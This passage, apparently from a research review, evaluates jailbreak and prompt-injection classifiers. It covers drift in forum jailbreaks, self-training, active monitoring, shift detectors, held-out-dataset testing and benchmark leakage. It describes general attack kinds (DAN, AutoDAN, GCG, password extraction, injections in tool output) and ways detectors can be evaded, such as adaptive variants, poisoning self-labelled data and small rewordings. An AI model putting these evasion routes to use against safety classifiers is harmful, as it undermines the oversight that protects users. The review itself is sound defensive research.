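Even at face value, the drift is mild compared with what *TESSERACT* found for Android malware. Piet and colleagues found that their classifier's confidence on jailbreaks fell only gradually. They conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly, which fits how long the large families in JailbreakHub lasted.

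The researchers also ran Meta's existing product PromptGuard on the entire dataset. It caught 86.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, about 11 percentage points less than the classifier trained on the first month. That classifier had trained on data from the same websites and the same pool of payloads as its test data, just as the RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat had trained on data from the same site and the same two weeks as its test set. PromptGuard also accepts only 512 tokens (word fragments), while the average jailbreak in JailbreakHub has 555. The researchers split long prompts into segments and used the highest score, which gives a long harmless prompt several chances to be flagged by mistake. PromptGuard's lower recall may have more to do with these disadvantages than with the attacks being collected from real use.

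### Retraining a classifier on its own labels

The obvious remedy for drift is to keep retraining on recent attacks, but someone has to label them. Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month of prompts, then tried using the classifier to label the rest. Each week, the current version labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They then trained the next version on all the data so far.

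At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this self-trained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained every week on correct labels. It still caught 99.7% in the last month when retrained only once a month.

Self-training works as long as most of the labels are right. When the current version of the classifier flags a new variant of a jailbreak, the variant enters the training data as an attack, and the next version learns its wording and is more likely to catch the variant after that. A variant that the current version misses enters the data as a harmless prompt, and the next version learns to let it through. Because jailbreaks change slowly, the classifier flags far more new variants than it misses.

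The dataset's design probably also helps the classifier, because each template appears many times with different payloads. The classifier may flag some copies, learn the template from them and catch the rest. Real users also copy popular jailbreaks, but the amount of repetition here comes from the sampling.

The table shows how easily the method breaks down. It gives recall in percent at a false positive rate of 1%.

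| Classifier | Data labelled by people | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | First month | Weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3B | First week | Weekly | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3B | First week | Monthly | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3B, training only an added output layer | First month | Weekly | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| TinyLlama | First month | Weekly | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |

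Every version reached at least 99.7% when trained on correct labels, so even the weaker models could learn the new jailbreaks. Three of the five did slightly worse when trained on their own labels than if the researchers had not retrained them. Most of these results come from single runs, so differences of half a point mean little, but the gap from the last column is too large to dismiss.

The self-trained classifier, which started from one week of labelled data, could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a classifier trained once on the same week and 99.8% for one trained with correct labels.

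Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data the classifier was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. The classifier has the most to learn from the prompts it is uncertain about, but it presumably also mislabels those prompts most often.

The self-trained classifier missed most attacks of completely new kinds. The researchers generated jailbreaks with AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text that makes a model comply. Neither method appears in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the classifier caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. Self-labelling cannot correct this, because the classifier would label about nine in ten of the new attacks as harmless and then train on those labels. These lab-constructed attacks were far harder for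 it to catch than the forum jailbreaks, which resembled its training data.

### Judging a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to catch such attacks. It needs no training on jailbreaks. It tests whether a prompt makes a model answer requests the model would normally refuse, rather than judging how the prompt is worded.

The process has three steps:

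1. The model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation tool checks the answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops there. This keeps costs down, since the later steps are too expensive to run on every prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the prompt into a template and a payload. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system inserts ten other payloads into the template, sends the results to Mistral and counts how many different kinds of harm the moderation tool finds in the answers. Five or more mark the template as a jailbreak.

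Each of the ten payloads is a request for a different kind of harm, and the researchers chose requests that Mistral refuses when asked directly. Only a universal jailbreak gets Mistral to produce many kinds of harm. If the template is harmless, Mistral refuses, and the number of kinds in its answers stays low. If the prompt is a long story written to get one particular answer, Mistral tends to ignore the new payload and continue the story, so every answer contains the same kind of harm and the count is one.

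At a false positive rate of 1%, the system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all jailbreaks. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It was less accurate than the self-trained classifier on the forum jailbreaks, but it caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. Most of the AutoDAN and GCG attacks it missed got through because GPT-4o-mini could not find the payload in partly nonsensical text.

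The method relies heavily on the moderation tool, both to select prompts to examine and to label answers as harmful. The researchers chose the tool after comparing it with several other classifiers, but it still flagged some harmless answers because they contained words such as "wound" or "abuse". The method can run only after the model has answered, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for analysts to study than to blocking them.

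Combining the two systems barely changed the overall score. Recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The self-trained classifier already handles this dataset almost perfectly, so a second system can add little. The second system would help when a new technique appeared, but that never happens in this dataset.

### Attacks and attackers missing from the dataset

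Piet and colleagues limited the dataset to universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work in a single message. This excluded about 65% of the deduplicated JailbreakHub prompts. Many of the excluded prompts were role-plays for one purpose, which are poorly suited to testing a universal jailbreak detector but made up much of what people were posting. Such prompts, and attacks spread over several messages, may drift at a different rate from the jailbreaks in the dataset.

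The researchers also assumed that attackers do not know about the classifier. This was true of the forum users, who were trying to get past ChatGPT's safety training in 2023, before the classifier existed. The dataset therefore records how jailbreaks changed in response to a different defence. An adaptive attacker could test variants against the classifier until one got through. With self-training, each use of that variant would enter the training data labelled as harmless.

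Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT after an update in November 2023 and found that about 71% of them worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 47.7% of the time. When the researchers changed 5% of the words in these, the success rate rose to 77.8%, and when they changed 10%, it rose to 85.7%. The experiment tested whatever defence OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but a classifier that had learned particular wordings could also be vulnerable to small changes.

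### Watching for a change without labels

An operator who cannot label new traffic may at least want a warning that it has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only the classifier's scores. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample from normal traffic, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

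D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If the two samples have the same distribution, D stays small. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on harmless traffic.

In one experiment, Leong fed the monitor 500 harmless prompts followed by jailbreaks from public collections. It detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, after 33 prompts on average. It succeeded in all ten runs with Llama Guard's scores and in seven of ten with scores from DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. About 39% of the jailbreaks came from ToxicChat and another third from a research benchmark, so only some of the attacks were collected from real use. The onset was also artificial, because the stream switched from no attacks to only attacks and the prompts were not in date order. An alarm in this setting means that many attacks have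 arrived, which a working classifier would also show by flagging them.

The monitor detects attacks reliably only when they make up a much larger share of traffic than they do in real use. In a simulation, attacks had to reach 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period could detect attacks at 4% of the stream, after about 930 prompts, but that is still 40 times the rate of one attack per thousand prompts used earlier to illustrate base rates. The false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed several kinds of harmless prompts.

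The monitor also tends to fail when the classifier does. Leong collected 22 machine-generated attacks that DeBERTa had misclassified as harmless and streamed them through the monitor, which failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The monitor uses only the classifier's scores, so it can't distinguish a low-scoring attack from harmless traffic.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, avoid this problem by monitoring the internal activity of the model under attack instead of a classifier's scores. They assume a stream made up entirely of attacks and try to detect when the attacker switches to an unfamiliar method. For each prompt, their system measures how unusual the model's activity would be for each known method. It raises an alarm only if the recent prompts fit none of the known methods. They tested it with 11 methods, mostly automated but including hand-written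 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and treated each in turn as unknown. A version that uses only the last ten prompts detected 45.8% of the switches to an unknown method, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%.

The methods that escaped detection were the ones most similar to a known method. Gradual change like that which Piet and colleagues found in forum jailbreaks might therefore never set off the alarm, though self-training handles this kind of change best.

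Qian and colleagues chose the switching points themselves, so their results aren't tied to calendar dates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also orders its attacks in successive waves by method, and describes a classifier that needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance on a new wave. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* comes closer to a test over time because it follows a commercial classifier through six rounds of updates, made in response to threats that appeared while it was in use.

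## Holding out whole datasets

The classifiers that did best on ToxicChat and on the forum jailbreaks had trained on data from the same sources as their test sets. A researcher can measure how much this helped by leaving one source out of the training data and testing on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with each of 18 public datasets, about 105,000 texts in all. With one language model, AUC was 0.996 when the classifier had trained on other texts from the test datasets and 0.912 when it had not.

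Fomin doesn't identify any of the datasets as attacks collected from real use, so the experiment can't show whether such attacks are harder to catch. It measures the effect of switching to an unfamiliar source, which also affects the results of any test that moves a classifier from lab data to real use.

### Two ways to split the data

Fomin's classifiers are probes, which read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. For the main experiment, Fomin recorded 4,096 numbers from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Logistic regression gave each number a weight and combined them into a score between 0 and 1. The probe flagged any message that scored above 0.5. Fomin kept the classifiers simple so that differences in the results would come from the testing method.

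About 47% of the texts are attacks, including blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only attacks, five only harmless texts, and six both.

The usual way to test a misuse classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. In each round, the classifier is tested on texts it hasn't trained on, but it has trained on thousands of others from the same datasets.

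Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the data by source. If D is the whole collection and Dᵢ is one dataset in it, the score for that dataset is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f(D∖Dᵢ), Dᵢ),

where f(D∖Dᵢ) is a classifier trained on everything except Dᵢ, and Metric is accuracy or another measure. With 17 datasets, this means training 17 classifiers. Each takes minutes with logistic regression, but the cost could be prohibitive for a large fine-tuned model.

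The method comes from research on classifiers that have to work on data from new sources, and some vendors have begun to use it. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a company's tests of its own detector on 16 public benchmarks, with a leave-one-dataset-out check on every release.

### How far the scores fell

Fomin repeated the comparison with activations from three other models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
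|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The classifier scores a random attack below a random harmless text in about one of every 250 comparisons at an AUC of 0.996, and in about one of every 11 at 0.912.

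Part of this drop may come from how Fomin calculated it. A dataset with only attacks or only harmless texts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Those scores come from 17 classifiers, and 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. If the scales differ, the pooled AUC falls even when each classifier ranks its own texts well.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling problem. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test set with one that was not. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

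| Dataset | Share of attacks | Source in training data | Source held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, and its gap of 2.5 points is well within sampling error. The four large gaps are much too big to be sampling error.

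Mosscap consists entirely of attempts to extract a password, so accuracy on it is the same as recall, and the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which consists of ordinary business emails, false positives rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An unfamiliar source of harmless text can therefore hurt a classifier about as much as an unfamiliar source of attacks.

### How the source gives away the label

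Fomin's proposed explanation is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. In 11 of the 17 datasets every text has the same label, so anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. In Mosscap, an extreme case, Fomin placed the same system prompt, an instruction to guard a particular password, in front of every attack. A classifier trained on part of Mosscap can score well on the rest by learning to recognise the effect of that instruction, whatever the attacker wrote.

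Email may cause a similar problem. Enron's emails are all harmless, while LLMail, another dataset in the collection, consists entirely of attacks formatted as emails. When Fomin holds out Enron, most of the emails left in the training data carry attacks, which could explain why the classifier flags so many of Enron's emails.

Fomin tested whether the activations contain enough information to identify a text's source by training a separate classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each number ideally stands for one recognisable concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time with these features and 89.1% with the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This is not very surprising, since the datasets differ in subject as well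 as style, and a person could also tell an email about a meeting from an attempt to steal a password. The result shows that an attack classifier could use the source as a clue, but not that it does.

Fomin therefore looked at how the classifier's weights change when a dataset is missing. Let wⱼ be the weight on feature j when the classifier trains on everything, and wⱼ,₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is held out. The feature's retention is

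rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ,₋ᵢ / wⱼ).

Suppose a feature's weight is 4 in the full classifier, stays near 4 when most datasets are removed one at a time, and drops to 1 when Mosscap is removed. The feature's retention is then 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, because its usefulness then depends heavily on a single dataset.

By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless texts as on attacks. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks, so they looked like real signs of an attack until Fomin removed the dataset they depended on.

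Low retention can mean that a feature relies on a quirk of one dataset, or that it detects a kind of attack only that dataset contains. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's shortcuts and is the collection's only source of password extraction. A feature that correctly recognised attempts to steal a password would therefore lose its weight when Mosscap was removed, and would count as a shortcut.

### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

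If shortcuts were responsible for the gap, removing them should help the classifier on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin tried seven standard methods:

- Training the classifier so that a second classifier could not tell which dataset a text came from changed accuracy on held-out datasets by +0.4 points, with large swings on individual datasets.
- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset changed it by −1.75 points.
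- Two ways of giving small datasets more weight changed it by −1.0 and −0.5 points.
- Giving each category of attack equal weight changed it by −0.8 points.
- Balancing attacks and harmless texts made no real difference.
- Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero changed it by +0.7 points.

Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets must also help to identify attacks. Large gains and losses on individual datasets also partly cancel out in the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools.

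Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier lowered its average AUC on the datasets with both kinds of text only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security* that probes respond to phrasing. They trained probes to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless instructions, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these questions as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the questions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as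 well as the probes on familiar data, which also suggests that the training task didn't require much understanding.

These probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but caught 0% to 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, two unfamiliar lab-constructed sets. Each probe was trained on only two datasets, far fewer than in Fomin's experiment, so a larger drop was to be expected. One of the two training sets of harmful requests was the broad list of questions that Shen and colleagues used, so a probe trained on it learned a different harm policy as well as a different style.

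### New kinds of attack

Holding out a dataset often removes a kind of attack from the training data along with the dataset's style. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found that leaving out kinds of attack can by itself cause a large drop in accuracy. The study uses a single synthetic dataset, so all the texts come from the same source. On a random split the classifier was 100% accurate, partly because 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set containing three kinds of attack that Akhi had kept out of the training data: attacks in encoded text, attacks split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

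The second test set also had new documents and new wordings for the familiar kinds of attack. The classifier still caught every attack of the two main familiar kinds, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised its score on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer whose classifier misses attacks from real use may therefore need only a few examples of the missed attacks to improve it, if they are of a recognisable kind.

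Fomin checked for this effect by holding out whole categories of attack. For harmful requests, accuracy fell by a further 26.5 points, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and a classifier trained on one does better on the other. For jailbreaks and for prompt injections in outside material, accuracy fell by only a point or less, so the other datasets in those categories had evidently helped little. This may be because the categories are so broad. For example, an instruction hidden in an email and one hidden in a tool's output belong to the same category but look very different.

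### Thresholds that don't carry over

Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 for every dataset, although the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Some of the accuracy may therefore have been lost because scores moved up or down together, which a new threshold could partly correct. But an operator needs suitable data to choose that threshold, and the choice of harmless text makes a large difference.

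Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Beyond AUROC*. They set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set also in Fomin's collection. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 20% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the language model. When they reset the threshold using ToxicChat prompts, average recall over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell by 20 to 36 points. The probe and the attacks stayed the same, so recall can fall this much just because an operator adjusts the threshold for real users.

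Such failures don't show up in AUC. Another detector in the study had an AUC of 0.918 on one kind of attack, slightly higher than Fomin's held-out figure. But at a false positive rate near 5%, it caught only 0.2% of those attacks, because nearly all of them scored just below the threshold.

Training on difficult harmless examples doesn't necessarily prevent false positives on prompts from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from its own dataset but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources. When the researchers added harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data, false positives nearly disappeared on their own curated prompts but remained common on the public ones. They chose both sets to be difficult, so these rates are higher than an ordinary service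 should expect.

### Comparing attacks by origin

Accuracy is the same as recall on datasets that contain only attacks, so those datasets are the easiest to compare. The table gives recall on Llama-3.1-8B when each dataset was held out.

| Dataset | Content | Origin | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool output | Lab | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Lab | 90.8% |
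| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | Contest | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions in emails | Contest | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | Unclear | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | Lab | 42.8% |

Members of the public submitted the Mosscap and LLMail attacks to contests, and recall on both falls between the lowest and highest recall on lab-constructed sets. Recall on AdvBench and HarmBench differs by 48 points, although both are lab-constructed sets of harmful requests. Whether an attack came from a lab or a contest is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to catch.

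Even which datasets are harder depends on technical choices. When Fomin recorded the activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, recall rose to 65.0% on HarmBench and fell to 29.1% on LLMail, making the lab-constructed set much easier than the contest set. Changing the language model can matter even more. Recall on InjecAgent was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

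The high score on InjecAgent with Llama may not reflect an ability to recognise attacks. InjecAgent's texts contain tool calls, while the five harmless datasets consist of emails, questions and instructions. A classifier that flagged any tool call would get full marks on InjecAgent, and the harmless datasets contain no tool calls that would expose the mistake.

If a study finds recall 20 points lower on harvested attacks than on one lab-constructed set, that difference is still smaller than the one between AdvBench and HarmBench, which are both lab-constructed. To attribute the drop to real use, researchers would need several datasets of each origin and evidence that moving from lab data to harvested data lowers recall more than moving from one lab set to another. Fomin's test also leaves out adaptive attackers, since every attack in the collection predates the classifier.

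### How existing products did

Fomin also ran several existing classifiers on the collection. PromptGuard 2 is the successor to the Meta product that Piet and colleagues tested, and Llama Guard 3 is a later version of Meta's classifier for harmful content. ProtectAI and Deepset each supply a small model that detects prompt injections. The Deepset model is separate from the dataset of the same name. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to label each text safe or unsafe.

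The table gives recall in percent, with false positives measured on the five harmless datasets. For three of the classifiers, it also gives the recall of Fomin's probe at the same false positive rate, always on datasets held out of the probe's training.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
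| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
| ProtectAI | 4.2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100.0 |
| Deepset | 82.4 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Many of the low scores reflect what the models were built to detect. Llama Guard screens for harmful content, and a request for a chatbot's password contains none. ProtectAI's model screens for injected instructions, so a blunt harmful request is outside its scope. Deepset's high recall has little value because the model also flagged four fifths of the harmless texts.

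In the paper's table, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%. This contradicts Fomin's claim in the introduction that the probe does better than PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at equal false positive rates. The probe clearly outperformed Llama Guard and the judge on these attacks, at higher false positive rates.

The perfect scores on password extraction are suspicious, because thousands of contestants' attempts, many of them presumably clumsy, should not all be equally easy to recognise. PromptGuard 2 received each conversation as plain text, including the same system prompt about guarding the password. If that prompt alone was enough to trigger the classifier, recall would be 100% whatever the contestants wrote. Testing the classifier on harmless conversations with the same system prompt would show whether this happened,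 but the collection has none.

Fomin could hold datasets out of the probe's training data but not out of the training data for the products, which most vendors don't publish. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined the training data for PIGuard, an open detector of prompt injections. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent using software tools. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. Other detectors did better on AgentDojo than on BIPIA. For example, PromptGuard 2's larger version caught 69.4% on AgentDojo and 10.4% on BIPIA.

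PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the output of simulated shopping tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the instructions gave it no advantage in the new setting. A detector from the developer Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of tool outputs. It had trained on other attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs. Liu found no text from either test in the training sources that could be checked.

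## When collected attacks are old and written ones are new

A classifier may catch collected attacks more easily than new ones written in a lab if it has trained on the collected ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts, including jailbreaks that people posted on forums in 2022 and 2023 and 145 prompts new to the study. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the classifier had trained on the public prompts or copies of them, a problem known as leakage. However, the new prompts also differ in kind from the old ones, and for some classifiers most of the drop comes from how Young calculated it.

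### Accuracy and recall on old and new prompts

The public part of the test has 1,300 prompts. About 700 are jailbreaks from the TrustAIRLab forum collection and the smaller jackhhao dataset. Another 100 are harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and 500 are ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations. The new part has 135 attacks and 10 harmless prompts. In 47 of the attacks, the user claims to be doing research, and in 28, the request looks like corporate security testing or market intelligence.

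Young measured accuracy, the share of all prompts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is hard to compare between the two parts because 38% of the public prompts are harmless and only 7% of the new ones are. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public part and 7% on the new part.

Recall avoids this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two parts, but it can be estimated from each classifier's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, labelled 1,183 public prompts and 49 new ones correctly, and 465 of those labels were on harmless prompts. If it passed all ten harmless prompts in the new part, it caught 39 of the 135 new attacks and 728 of the 800 public ones. If it passed none of them, it caught 49 new attacks and 718 public ones. The table gives the resulting ranges as percentages.

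| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 83–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
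| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The top three classifiers still lost more than 30 points. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but its recall fell by at most 3 and may have risen. Young's conclusion that every classifier did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

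Young names IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. It caught about half the attacks in each part. It labelled only 12.5% of all harmful prompts safe, but for roughly another 38% it gave no verdict the scoring software could read. In 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. It also flagged 25.7% of the harmless prompts, so its steady score is a weak reason to choose it.

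### Results on the forum jailbreaks alone

Young breaks down the errors by source only for all ten classifiers together.

| Attacks | Origin | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench requests | Lab, public | 8.9–27.8%, depending on category |
| jackhhao jailbreaks | Public collection | 54.8% |
| Forum jailbreaks | Harvested | 56.9% |
| Research framing | Lab, new | 76.6% |
| Business framing | Lab, new | 96.8% |

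The collected attacks were harder to catch than the old attacks written in the lab and easier to catch than the new ones. The classifiers labelled 45.9% of the forum jailbreaks as safe, and the other 11 percentage points of error are presumably unreadable answers.

There are no separate forum results for each classifier, but the available figures show that the usual order is reversed for Qwen3Guard-8B. It missed at most 82 public attacks. Even if all of them were among the 401 forum jailbreaks in Young's error table, it caught at least 79% of those jailbreaks, compared with at most 36% of the new attacks.

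Differences in harm policy probably explain much of the variation between classifiers. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a category for prompts that try to override a model's instructions, so a jailbreak template counts as unsafe even when it contains no harmful request. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) treats jailbreaking as a separate risk from general harm, so the result can depend on which risk the operator checks for. A classifier that checks only for harmful content could reasonably pass many forum jailbreaks, since most of them are templates without a harmful request.

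### What the new prompts ask for

Some of the new prompts are barely attacks. The examples in Young's appendix include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, an apprentice locksmith's request to explain lockpicking, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A shop might want its chatbot to resist the refund plea, but few harm policies forbid it. Young had labelled the borderline questions as prompts to refuse, and the classifiers made errors on 88.9% of them.

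The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 out of a possible 1. They evidently shared a definition of harm, but the classifiers' developers may have used a different one.

Qwen3Guard could also easily have labeled the borderline questions "controversial". Young's description of the scoring rules mentions only "safe" and "unsafe" for this classifier. If the software didn't count "controversial" as unsafe, it understated the classifier's recall in strict mode, possibly by a lot.

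The small number of new prompts matters less, because Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 prompts, far less than Qwen3Guard-8B's drop. However, categories with ten prompts each are too small to compare. Young also acknowledges a bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to work.

### Evidence for and against leakage

Forum jailbreaks have entered training data. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used the collection by Shen and colleagues as one of four sources of prompts for an Nvidia training set. *JavelinGuard* (2025) lists the same collection among the training data for another detector. The Qwen team doesn't name the sources of its human-labelled data, so outsiders can't check whether it also trained Qwen3Guard on this collection.

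WildGuard is the best evidence that a large gap can occur without leakage. Its published training set, described in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), has 86,759 items, most of them machine-written, and none of the listed sources is a forum collection. Yet WildGuard's recall fell by about 40 points or more on Young's new prompts. The training set may still include some forum text, because 944 of the harmful prompts come from real chatbot conversations, and users paste in jailbreaks they have found online. Searching the training set for Young's public prompts would show how many of them it contains.

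The prompts that most classifiers missed are also evidence against widespread leakage. At least seven of the ten classifiers missed each of 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks such as DAN and requests framed as research. DAN is among the most widely copied jailbreaks, so it should have been one of the easiest to catch if most classifiers had memorised public attacks. The three classifiers with high public recall may still have memorised them.

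*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker contrast and also attributes it to memorisation. A ProtectAI detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are direct requests, which a ProtectAI detector also missed entirely in Fomin's tests because they were outside its scope, so memorisation may not be needed to explain the zero. *GuardNet* also treats its JailbreakBench prompts as unseen, while Young counts that benchmark as public.

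### A test that would separate the explanations

Young concedes that the results can't prove leakage. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the forum jailbreaks and once without them, and then test both versions on those jailbreaks and on unseen ones in the same style. If R is recall,

leakage effect = (R_with,old − R_without,old) − (R_with,unseen − R_without,unseen).

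Suppose that adding the forum jailbreaks to the training data raises recall from 70% to 95% on those same jailbreaks and from 70% to 85% on the unseen ones. The 15-point gain on the unseen jailbreaks comes from learning something about the style. The additional 10 points on the jailbreaks used in training are the leakage effect, because the classifier was trained on the prompts it is being tested on.

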